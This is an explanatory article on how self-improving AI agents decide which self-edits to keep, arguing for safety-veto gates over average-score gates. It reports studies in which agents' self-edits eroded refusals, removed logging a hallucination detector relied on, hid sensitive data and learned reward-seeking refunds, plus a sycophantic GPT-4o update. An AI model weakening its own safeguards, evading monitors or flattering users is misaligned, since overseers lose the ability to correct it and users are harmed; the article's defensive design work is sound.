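# Gating an AI agent's self-edits on safety tests rather than on average quality

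## How a self-improving agent decides which changes to keep

A self-improving agent is an AI system that proposes changes to its own parts, tests them, and continues from the versions that pass. Most current ones consist of a large language model, which produces text and choices, and a harness, which is the set of prompts, notes, tools and rules that turn the model into an agent. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions of a harness. Some are routine, such as shortening a long conversation to fit the model's input. But the harness also contains the sandbox, permissions and approval steps, so an agent that is free to edit its whole harness can edit its own safeguards.

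A self-edit is a change that an agent proposes to itself, and a gate is the rule that accepts or rejects it. The usual gate compares average scores, but an average can rise while one safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, gets worse. Some gates therefore also run safety tests and reject any change that fails one. How well either kind of gate works depends on the rest of the self-improvement loop and on how reliable the scores are.

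### One round of the loop

The incumbent is the version of the agent now in use. Each round starts by running the incumbent on a set of tasks and recording the results. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), the incumbent attempts 48 development tasks four times each. The score, the counts of each type of failure and the worst cases then go to a proposer, in this case another language model, Kimi K3. The proposer writes two self-edits and, for each, a condition under which the loop should undo it.

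Applying a self-edit to the incumbent produces a candidate, which also gets four runs per task. The gate rejects a candidate if its mean score drops by more than 0.02, if its share of healthy runs drops by 0.05, or if it fails to submit an answer or repeats the same tool call more often than the incumbent. The better of the accepted candidates becomes the new incumbent, and the loop measures it afresh before starting the next round. If no candidate passes, the old incumbent stays.

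Wei and colleagues write the same thing compactly. Let $H_{k-1}$ be the incumbent harness and $B_k$ the record of its runs in round $k$. Then

$$H_k = \text{Update}(H_{k-1}, B_k),$$

and $H_k = H_{k-1}$ when the gate admits nothing. Their definition has one firm restriction: a candidate may change the checks that the agent applies to its own work, but never the final assessment that scores it. Without this restriction, the cheapest way to a higher score would often be to edit the scorer.

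### What an agent can edit

A single acceptance rule can cover edits to almost any part of an agent. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a system for personal AI on people's own devices, applies one rule to edits of prompts, tool descriptions, memory settings, runtime settings and model weights (the numbers that training sets).

The lightest kind of self-edit changes only text. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses agents that keep a "skill document" of standing notes on workflow, tool use and decision rules. An optimizer rewrites passages of this document without changing the model, and the gate accepts or rejects the rewrites.

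In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system they built to rewrite the program of an AI research agent. They grade each rewritten agent by giving it a fixed set of research tasks and a fixed budget, then scoring its solutions on data it never sees. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, including a new search policy and ways of compressing the agent's memory. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

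Since late 2026, some agents have also edited their own weights directly. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that reads its own right and wrong answers to mathematics problems, inspects its internal activity, and writes a short program that alters its weights. No training step follows, and if the edit passes the gate, the altered model writes the next one.

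### From proofs to benchmark scores

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest gate anyone has proposed, and one of the oldest. Its theoretical program contains a formal description of its own code, hardware and goal, and a procedure that searches for proofs. The program may replace any part of itself, including the search procedure, once it has proved that making the replacement now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code leaves open the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that making the change now is better than waiting.

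If the axioms are true, a gate that requires proof never accepts a harmful change. But as Schmidhuber pointed out, the machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove beneficial, and a real machine must find the proof within its limits of time and memory. For agents that run on language models, this rules out practically every improvement. Nobody can prove, for example, that a new test-running tool will help a coding agent, because the same tool may help one agent and confuse another.

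*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces proof with evidence. The system starts from one simple coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent agent, which examines logs of its own failures and edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code enters an archive, even if it scores below its parent. The score only affects how likely an agent is to become a parent later. Because scores are noisy and tests cost money, the system tests a new agent on 10 tasks first, then on 60 if it does well, and only tests the strongest agents on 200.

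*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examines how much of that rise came from good edits and how much from selecting the versions that scored best. In the public logs, a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. The paper then simulated the run using a mix of helpful and harmful edits whose true effects averaged zero. The median best score across the simulations was 51%, almost exactly what the real system reached. The simulation takes its settings from the same logs and does not exclude other explanations, but it suggests that selection alone could have produced the rise, which would make the method of selection very important.

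In 2026 the work spread from coding agents to harnesses in general, and *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists validation gates among the designs that came with this shift. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it can also edit the procedure that writes the improvements, but they kept the evaluation fixed. A few researchers studied the gate itself. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) argues that the field has spent nearly all its effort on proposing better changes and has relied on a single unexamined habit to decide which ones to keep.

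### The greedy gate and the safety test

That habit is the greedy gate. Run an agent $a$ on $n$ test items and let $v(a, x_i)$ be 1 if it solves item $x_i$ and 0 if it does not. The aggregate score is

$$\hat{S}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(a, x_i),$$

and the greedy gate accepts a candidate exactly when $\hat{S}(\text{candidate}) > \hat{S}(\text{incumbent})$. Any lead will do. Zhang and Li use a version of this rule: each generation produces eight candidates, and the one with the largest positive gain on 500 hidden problems goes into the weights. The four accepted edits gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 percentage points. With four answers per problem, a gain of 0.10 points amounts to two more correct answers in 2,000, and that edit was the best of eight. Over the whole run the score on the gate's own problems rose by 2.50 points and the score on a separate test set by 1.45, the sort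 of gap one would expect if some of the accepted gains were luck.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter loop, in which an agent does household tasks in a text simulation and edits its own weights between working sessions. An edit must first do well on practice tasks and then hold up on reserved tasks, which the agent could not use while writing the edit. Over four sessions the agent kept one edit. In another session it withdrew an edit because the gain on the practice tasks was not confirmed on the reserved ones.

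All these gates measure how well the agent does its job. A safety test is a set of test cases that measures one safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or staying within the permissions that a user has granted. A greedy gate either leaves such cases out or mixes them into the average. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that if a benchmark does not capture safety, a self-improving loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) recounts a small example in which the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging that its own hallucination detector relied on. A veto gate scores safety tests separately and rejects any candidate that fails one, whatever its aggregate score. The safety test scores are still subject to the same noise as every other score.

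### Three sources of noise

The first source of noise is the choice of test items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, the second is not reliably better, because a different draw of 100 questions would typically move each score by about five, which is more than the lead of two.

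An agent's score also varies from run to run because its behavior is partly random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 SWE-bench tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores still varied when the model was set to always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning first differed at the 94th token. In one run the agent then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

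The grader makes mistakes as well. A coding task comes with automated tests, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, usually made by another language model. The grader behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests whether people can trick models into giving harmful answers, passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as hazardous. If an edit doubled an agent's true rate of hazardous responses from 10% to 20%, a grader with those error rates would show a rise of only about five points, from about 42% to 47%.

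Repeating the runs averages out the agent's randomness, and adding test items reduces the effect of which items happened to be chosen, but more runs do not correct a mistake the grader makes every time. Scoring the candidate and the incumbent with the same grader cancels some of its error. It may not cancel all of it, because unusual output formats are harder to judge and a self-edit could change the format of an agent's answers as well as their content.

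### False acceptance, false rejection and power

Noise can make a gate keep a candidate that doesn't actually meet the gate's criterion (a false acceptance) or discard one that does (a false rejection).

Suppose the current agent solves 50% of tasks of a given kind in the long run, while one candidate would solve 48% and another 52%. The gate's decision can't use these long-run rates, only the results of a finite test. The table gives the approximate chance that each candidate passes if every agent attempts each task once and the results are independent.

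| Test and rule | Worse candidate (48%) passes | Better candidate (52%) passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, any lead is enough | 36% | 58% |
| 100 tasks, lead of at least 12 tasks | 3% | 9% |
| 2,500 tasks, any lead is enough | 8% | 92% |

With 100 tasks, the greedy gate does little better than a coin flip. Requiring a large lead nearly eliminates false acceptances, but the gate then rejects the better candidate nine times out of ten. Reducing both errors at once requires more evidence.

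Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. In the first row, the power to detect the two-point improvement is 58%. A safety test needs to detect losses, so low power leads to false acceptances, in which the test misses a loss and the agent keeps a change that made it less safe.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine full benchmark runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. On 500 tasks, that comes to 4,500 and 18,000 attempts per agent, and these figures account only for the randomness of the runs. Running both versions on the same items and comparing them item by item makes smaller differences detectable. Wang calculates that on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, this method combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers the smallest detectable difference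 from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. If the evidence is still inconclusive, a gate can abstain, which means keeping the incumbent.

### Why an accepted error costs more in a loop

A wrong verdict can do more damage in a self-improvement loop than in a single comparison of two models, because later changes build on it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes this dependence in its formal model, where the accepted candidate takes over the user's tasks and also generates the next modifications. A flaw that gets through then stays in every later candidate unless a later edit happens to remove it, and it may make those later edits worse.

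Accepting a worse candidate by mistake also lowers the standard for later ones. Suppose a candidate has lost some of its ability to refuse harmful requests, but the gate accepts it and it becomes the new incumbent. If the next candidate has the same weakness, comparing it with this incumbent will show no loss.

Luck can also make the standard too high. AIDE² treats the agent with the highest grade so far as the incumbent, so if that grade was partly luck, later candidates have to beat a grade the incumbent might not reach again. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* guards against this by taking a fresh measurement at the end of each round, which requires extra runs.

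A false rejection does less lasting damage than a false acceptance, because the incumbent is unchanged and the proposer can come up with the same idea again. The gate built by Wang and colleagues can therefore count a newly broken item more heavily than a newly solved one. Their reason is that an accepted edit is permanent. Systems with an archive can recover from a bad edit by branching again from an older agent. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always continued from the latest working version, the score on SWE-bench started at 20%, as in the full system, and never rose above 23.3%. They attribute this to poor edits that made later improvement harder. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the archive, since that variant did not select on score either, and a paper by He can reproduce the flat curve from the missing selection alone.

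A run may put hundreds of candidate edits through the gate, often using the same test items, so bad edits have many chances to be accepted even if the error rate per decision is low.

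## How a rising average can hide a loss of safety

Suppose a test suite has 450 ordinary tasks and 50 safety items, ten for each of five behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests or asking before deleting files. The incumbent solves 60% of the ordinary tasks and passes every safety item. A candidate solves 66% of the ordinary tasks but refuses only four of the ten harmful requests. Assume for now that the scores contain no random error.

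| | Incumbent | Candidate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, of 450 | 270 | 297 | +27 |
| Harmful requests refused, of 10 | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Other safety items passed, of 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| All items, of 500 | 320 (64.0%) | 341 (68.2%) | +21 |

The aggregate score rises by 4.2 points, so a greedy gate accepts the candidate. The gate would have compared the same two scores if the candidate had kept all ten refusals and solved 21 more tasks.

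A candidate that refuses none of the ten harmful requests would still pass the gate if it solved 11 more tasks, because those requests make up only 2% of the suite. This trade-off depends on the make-up of the suite. With 4,500 tasks instead of 450, the same six-point gain in task success would add 270 passed items, against the same six lost refusals. Somebody who adds coding tasks to measure coding more precisely also reduces the weight of each refusal in the average, probably without noticing. Wang and colleagues, who built SAGE, found that gates on the aggregate score also accept edits that break ordinary tasks the agent could already solve.

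### The argument against averaging

The case against using an average as the only criterion has two premises:

1. An average lets gains on some items pay for losses on others.
2. Some losses of safety should not be for sale, whatever the agent gains in return.

If both are true, a gate that looks only at the average will sometimes accept a change that it ought to reject.

Gains on some items can offset losses on safety items because the aggregate depends only on how many items the candidate passes, not on which ones. This requires enough items left to gain, which matters when safety items carry extra weight, since each safety loss then takes more gains to offset.

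Most of the argument depends on a value judgement that some losses should not be accepted in exchange for gains elsewhere. One reason to accept this judgement is that the people harmed are often not the people who benefit. If an agent leaks a stranger's medical records, the extra tasks it finishes for its user don't help the stranger. Some harms are also permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

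This premise is easy to take too far, because an agent that refuses everything passes every refusal test and is useless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents became safer when their memory included past refusals, but also began to refuse harmless requests. If a candidate answers a borderline question that its predecessor refused, its score on a refusal test may fall although nobody is worse off. The premise therefore covers only behaviours for which somebody has decided that a loss is unacceptable, and it assumes that the tests measure those behaviours properly.

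A plain average gives refusing one malware request the same weight as solving one coding task, simply because each is one item. Anyone who deploys an agent accepts some risk in exchange for its usefulness, so it is reasonable to argue that safety can be weighed against other gains, and that calling a behaviour non-negotiable only hides the tradeoff. But this is a poor defence of the plain average, because if safety can be traded for usefulness, somebody should at least choose how much weight each gets.

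### Giving safety items more weight

The obvious way to choose a price is to count each safety item $w$ times. Write $\Delta T$ for the change in the number of tasks solved and $\Delta S$ for the change in the number of safety items passed. The gate then accepts a candidate when

$$\Delta T + w\,\Delta S > 0.$$

Dividing by the total weight to get a proper average doesn't change the result, because both versions are run on the same suite. In the example, the condition for accepting the edit becomes $27 - 6w > 0$, so any weight above 4.5 blocks the edit.

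But a weight of 4.5 works only for this edit. With a weight of 5, a candidate that lost the same six refusals and solved 40 more tasks would still pass. The incumbent fails 180 tasks, so no candidate can gain more than 180. With a weight above 180, a net loss of even one safety item therefore outweighs any possible gain on tasks. A weight above 450 does the same for every incumbent, however few tasks it solves.

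So the defender of averages is right that, on a finite test suite, a large enough weight on safety stops task gains from offsetting a net loss of safety.

A weight meant only to prevent losses on safety items also rewards gains by the same amount. Suppose the weight is 181 and the incumbent passes 49 of the 50 safety items. A candidate that passes all 50, perhaps by luck, may fail 180 of the 270 tasks that the incumbent solved and still score one point higher, so the gate would accept it.

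A weighted sum also lets a gain in one safety behaviour offset a loss in another. Suppose the incumbent refuses nine of ten harmful requests and asks before deleting files in five of ten cases, while a candidate refuses five and asks in nine. Both pass 14 safety items, so $\Delta S = 0$ and the weight has no effect. The gate accepts the candidate if it solves just one more task, even with a weight of a million.

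Giving each behaviour its own weight doesn't help, because no choice of weights protects two behaviours that can each improve or get worse. Refusals need the higher weight to stop the agent from trading one refusal for one extra request for permission, but requests for permission need the higher weight to stop the opposite trade. If the weights are equal, either trade leaves the average unchanged, and a single task again decides whether it rises.

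The exception is an incumbent that passes every safety item, as in the 500-item example. An edit to it cannot offset a safety loss with a safety gain elsewhere, so a weight above 180 blocks any loss on any behaviour. However, agents rarely get a perfect score on a hard safety test, and the protection disappears once the incumbent fails a single item.

Safety behaviours do move in opposite directions in practice. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) evaluates SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by training on increasingly difficult tasks that it generates itself. The agent was tested on 140 risky cases in ten categories, before and after this training. On phishing websites, the rate at which it completed unsafe actions rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. On cases involving reCAPTCHA, the test that websites use to keep out bots, the rate fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. The overall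 rate rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, so an average over safety items would have caught this decline in safety, but the improvement on reCAPTCHA offset part of the damage elsewhere. Each category has only a handful of cases, so the category figures are rough.

### Losses of safety without an attacker

The 500-item example is invented, and its relevance depends on whether real self-edits that improve task performance also affect safety. Several groups have tested this.

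Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, SE-Agent, work on 50 real software problems for three rounds. SE-Agent distils its past attempts into notes on strategy, and its underlying model was Qwen3-Coder-480B. They then gave the model 160 requests to write malicious code, with and without the notes. The model refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the notes, the remaining quarter of the answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The notes came from ordinary bug fixing, and nobody had tampered with them.

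The two conditions also differed in their instructions. Without notes, the instructions told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant. With notes, they also told it to learn from earlier successes and use the same strategies, which may explain some of the fall in refusals. The wording clearly matters, because refusals recovered to 66.9% when the researchers told the model to treat the notes as reference only and decide for itself. That was still far below the original level.

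Zhao and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, in which agents gathered experience from harmless web tasks before receiving harmful ones. All seven models they tested complied with the harmful tasks more often after gathering experience. GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%. To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, the researchers took agents that kept learning as they worked and replaced their stored experience with padding of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the experience and 38% with the padding. DeepSeek-V3.2's rates were 64% and 49%, compared with 48% before any learning. This is good evidence that the content of the experience caused the increase.

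The researchers attribute this to the experience from harmless tasks, which is all about getting things done and contains no examples of stopping. In most of the cases they read where a safe response had become unsafe, the cases involved either a general recipe for completing tasks or an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a house.

In a minority of cases, the agent had previously failed to produce a valid command, and the stored examples taught it the right format. This accounted for 39% of the failures for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on household tasks. In these cases, the agent may have been just as willing to cause harm before, but unable to. Its score on a test that counts completed harm falls whether it has become less cautious or has only learned the format, and an operator would want to know about both.

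Edits to other parts of an agent can have similar effects. Shao and colleagues also studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its own solutions. After this training, a seven-billion-parameter coding model refused 0.6% of the malware requests, down from 31.3%. Related models, tested repeatedly during 200 steps of training, gradually became less safe.

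A simulated customer-service agent's safety held steady until about the sixtieth round, then fell suddenly. Shortly before the fall, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It stored the episode, and from then on it favoured refunds because they were associated with high ratings.

### SEABench: more tasks finished, more safety failures

Unlike these experiments, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) was designed to trace a particular failure back to earlier self-edits. Its agent is a personal assistant with access to 89 files of a fictional user's email, calendar, finances, health records and so on. The agent first does ordinary work, during which it may rewrite its operating rules, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then freeze it and give it new tasks, each of which it could complete safely. They give the same tasks to a copy of the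 agent that never edited itself.

The self-edited agents completed 47.2% of the 720 test tasks, and their twins completed 35.7%. Completion rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and editable part. But the self-edited agents failed the safety criteria on 316 of the tasks, while the twins failed them on none.

The twin's zero is largely a product of the method. The benchmark starts from tasks that the twin handles safely, then rewrites each one up to five times, looking for a version on which only the self-edited agent fails. The result of 316 against 0 therefore shows that such failures exist and can be found, but not how common they are. The rewritten tasks can also strongly invite failure. In one published example, the request itself asked for banking details to be included in a note telling a friend about being late for dinner. The agent, which had earlier adopted a standing rule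 to include full insurance details in administrative messages, sent the friend a bank account number.

Das and colleagues also counted failures across every version of the tasks that the search produced, including those it discarded. The self-edited agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the twins failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer but still biased against the self-edited agents, because the search favoured versions on which they failed. Only the self-edited agent failed on 514 versions, and only the twin failed on 242. Self-editing therefore removed some unsafe behaviour as well as adding some, so a single total is misleading.

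Edits to tools led to the most failures, on 56% of test tasks, compared with 39% for operating rules and 37% for memory. In one case, the agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive data only if the caller switched that option on. A tool like that can work well on the task that prompted it.

### When some of the experience is malicious

*Practice Makes Unsafe*, by Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), is often relevant to the same question but answers a different one, because its agents face an attacker. The agents turn their experience into skills, which are saved procedures they can reuse. Each test sequence has 21 tasks: nine malicious ones, nine related harmless ones, and three harmless ones in a new session where only the skills carry over.

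A user might ask an agent to set up a code repository so that it sends local configuration files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address. If the agent saves this procedure as its standard set-up, someone may innocently ask for the standard set-up on a new project much later, and the new repository will also send out its configuration files.

The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All of them saved some unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the fresh session. Compared with agents that did not learn, 15 combinations completed more harmless tasks and 17 completed more malicious ones. Anyone choosing a learning method by its success on harmless tasks would have missed the increase in completed malicious tasks.

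When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the fresh session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so their study gives little support to the idea that harmless experience alone makes an agent dangerous. This doesn't contradict the results of Zhao and colleagues and Shao and colleagues, who gave their agents harmful requests and found them less likely to refuse. The final tasks in Mao and colleagues' study were innocent requests, on which an agent does harm only if it has picked up a bad procedure. An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests and still carry out innocent ones safely.

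### Which of these loops had a gate

Most of the systems in these studies kept their self-edits without testing them, or chose which experiences to learn from without checking how learning from them changed the agent.

| System | What decided whether a change stayed |
|---|---|
| SE-Agent's notes (Shao and colleagues) | No gate |
| AFlow's workflows (Shao and colleagues) | Best score on coding tasks |
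| Web and household agents (Zhao and colleagues) | No gate |
| SEABench's assistant (Das and colleagues) | No gate; the agent saw feedback on task completion but none on safety |
| SkillClaw, AutoSkill and Hermes's built-in learning (Mao and colleagues) | No test of the agent's performance |
| EvoSkill (Mao and colleagues) | Learned only from failed tasks, with no test of the new skill |
| SkillsVote (Mao and colleagues) | Learned only from successful tasks, with no test of the new skill |
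| SkillOpt (Mao and colleagues) | New version had to beat the current one on replayed tasks |

Only AFlow and SkillOpt compared versions of the agent by their scores. AFlow searches for better workflows, which are the sequences of steps in which a system calls its model. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on programming problems and kept the workflow that solved the most. The refusal rate for malware requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

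The winning workflow generates three answers independently and combines them into one. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a malware request can be the most harmful one. In one case it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message. This is a single run with a model that already refused few such requests. It is still the closest match to the 500-item example, because the search selected only for task success and there was a large loss in a behaviour that the score did not include.

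SkillOpt has a true greedy gate, but in this experiment the score counted a completed goal as a success even when the goal was harmful. Mao and colleagues chose this score to test whether the gate would lock in harmful procedures. Completion of malicious tasks rose for three of the four agents, most for Hermes (from 43.6% to 66.2%), and fell for Codex (from 65.3% to 56.4%). By the main judge's count, no harm carried over into the fresh session.

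These studies therefore give little evidence of how often greedy gates fail. They do show that an edit reaching a gate can improve task performance while making safety worse, and nothing in a greedy gate would stop such an edit.

### A human precedent: GPT-4o in April 2025

People have made the same mistake without any self-improvement loop. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes what went wrong.

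Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tested for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against favourable results, and it released the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds similarly went wrong by learning from the approval of the people it served.

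OpenAI's case only partly resembles the 500-item example. In that example, the suite measured the failing behaviour, but the average hid the failure. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so no weighting of the tests could have helped. The people making the decision did receive a warning, but good results elsewhere outweighed it. OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the trials with users look good.

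## Rules that let one failed safety test block a change

If one bad safety result can block a change, the gate needs a definition of "bad". The definition can compare the edited agent with a fixed standard or with the current agent, and it can reject any shortfall or allow small ones. These choices can lead to different decisions about the same edit even when every score is exact, so we can ignore noise for now.

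### Four criteria

Suppose a gate uses $K$ safety tests and one quality score. Let $b$ be the incumbent and $c$ the candidate. For any agent $a$, let $s_k(a)$ be its score on safety test $k$ and $q(a)$ its quality, with higher numbers better. A veto gate accepts the candidate when

$$q(c) > q(b) \quad \text{and} \quad c \text{ passes test } k \text{ for every } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

A candidate that fails one test out of ten gets the same answer as one that fails all ten. There are at least three ways to define a pass:

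- Floor: $s_k(c) \ge f_k$, where $f_k$ is a fixed minimum for test $k$.
- No loss: $s_k(c) \ge s_k(b)$.
- Tolerance: $s_k(c) \ge s_k(b) - \varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is the largest loss the gate allows on test $k$.

A floor sets the same minimum score however well the incumbent did, so under a floor of 90%, an agent that refuses 99% of harmful requests can drop to 91% and still pass. Under the no-loss criterion, each candidate must at least match the incumbent, so every gain raises the minimum. A tolerance allows a small drop from the incumbent's score, but these drops can add up over successive edits because each candidate is compared only with the latest incumbent.

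All three reject an edit that only makes the agent safer, because quality has to rise. A fourth criterion, tolerance plus gain, fixes this by treating quality as one more test. Write $s_0$ for quality. The gate accepts when

$$s_k(c) \ge s_k(b) - \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for all } k = 0, \dots, K, \quad \text{and} \quad s_j(c) > s_j(b) \ \text{ for at least one } j.$$

Statisticians have proposed a criterion of this form for approving updates to medical software. If the tolerances are generous, a candidate can pass even if it gains only a single point on one test and does slightly worse on all the others.

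With the tolerances at zero this can't happen. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, use that version, although neither of their two tests measures safety. Their agent edits its own harness after studying its failures on one set of tasks, the held-in set. A second, held-out set stays hidden from the agent and serves only the gate. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ are the changes in the number of tasks passed on each set, the gate accepts when

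$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \quad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0, \quad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0.$$

An edit that gains ten tasks on one set and loses one on the other fails, even though the total rises by nine. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the final harness did better on both sets than the initial harness. However, when several edits pass in the same round, the algorithm merges them without applying the rule to the merged harness, so it may miss harm that the edits cause only in combination.

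A gate can also mix criteria. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes one that accepts a candidate only if all of the following hold:

- its performance on held-out tasks rises by at least $\tau_p$;
- its safety score is at least $\tau_s$, which is a floor;
- its risk score rises by at most $\tau_r$, which is a tolerance;
- any change to its permissions is on an approved list;
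- the record of where the edit came from is complete, and the operator can undo the edit.

Yang proposes this design but reports no implementation. The condition on permissions is still attractive because software can compare two lists of permissions exactly, without running any test cases.

### Five candidates under seven rules

Suppose an agent takes three tests of 100 items each. Two are safety tests, one with harmful requests and one with situations in which the agent might delete files without asking. The third measures ordinary tasks. The last column counts items that the incumbent passes and the candidate fails.

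| Version | Harmful requests refused | Deletion cases handled safely | Tasks solved | Items broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 90 | 80 | 70 | |
| Coder | 82 | 80 | 90 | 8 |
| Lopsided | 89 | 95 | 72 | 1 |
| Repair | 90 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Refuser | 100 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Reshuffle | 90 | 80 | 75 | 6 |

Refuser declines every request, so it never helps with a harmful one and never deletes a file. Reshuffle refuses six harmful requests that the incumbent accepted and accepts six that the incumbent refused.

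Three other kinds of rule are easy to confuse with a veto. A weighted sum adds up the scores, here with each safety item counting twice. Under a strict ranking, the gate first compares the total of the two safety scores and uses task scores only to break a tie. A cap on broken items accepts a candidate that repairs more items than it breaks and breaks at most two.

| Rule | Coder | Lopsided | Repair | Refuser | Reshuffle |
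|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 75 | accept | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| No loss | reject | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| Tolerance of 2 | reject | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| Tolerance of 2 plus gain | reject | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| Weighted sum | accept | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| Safety first | reject | accept | accept | accept | accept |
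| Cap of 2 broken items | reject | accept | accept | reject | reject |

No two rules agree on all five candidates. An ordinary improvement, which solves more tasks and breaks nothing, would pass all seven.

### Weighted sums and strict rankings

The weighted sum accepts Coder because its 20 extra tasks outweigh eight lost refusals at double weight. Raising the weight enough to reject Coder would admit Refuser, which gains 30 safety items and loses 70 tasks. With weight $w$ on each safety item, Coder passes when $20 - 8w > 0$, or $w$ below 2.5, and Refuser passes when $30w - 70 > 0$, or $w$ above about 2.33. Every weight therefore accepts at least one of them, and a weight of 2.4 accepts both. A veto gate with a tolerance rejects both because it doesn't let gains on one measure offset losses on the other.

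Ranking agents by safety first, and by quality only to break ties, differs from a veto because it rewards safety without limit. Refuser wins under this ranking because its safety total is higher, even though it fails every task. If the safety score is fine-grained enough that ties are rare, quality has almost no influence on which agent survives. Under a veto, an agent only has to be safe enough, and quality determines which of the passing agents survives.

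Ranking also requires a single ordering of agents by safety. Adding the two scores lets a gain in one behaviour offset a loss in the other. Comparing agents on refusals first would reject Lopsided for losing one refusal, but accept an agent that gained one refusal and deleted files freely.

### Caps on broken items

A cap depends on the results for individual items, so it catches Reshuffle when the other rules don't. Reshuffle scores the same as the incumbent on the refusal test, but whether it is acceptable depends on which requests the agent now handles differently. If it refuses six requests for rude jokes that it used to fulfill and helps with six malware requests that it used to refuse, it has become more dangerous even though its score is unchanged.

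Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, use a cap for agents that work with electronic health records. These agents keep a small library of written skills, and each self-edit adds, changes or removes a skill. The gate tries every candidate on 36 earlier tasks, drawn in equal numbers from those that the agent had failed and those it had passed. Because the library may have changed since those results, the gate first reruns the current library on the same tasks. Let $F_0$ be the number of previously failed tasks that the current library now solves, and $R_0$ the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. $F(c)$ and $R(c)$ are the same counts for the candidate. The gate accepts only if

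$$\big(F(c) - F_0\big) - \big(R(c) - R_0\big) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad R(c) \le R_0.$$

The first condition alone would allow an edit that adds three new successes and two new failures, but the second would reject it. If the best candidate passes the gate but still fails some previously passed tasks, the model that writes the skills can narrow the edit, and the gate tests the narrower version too.

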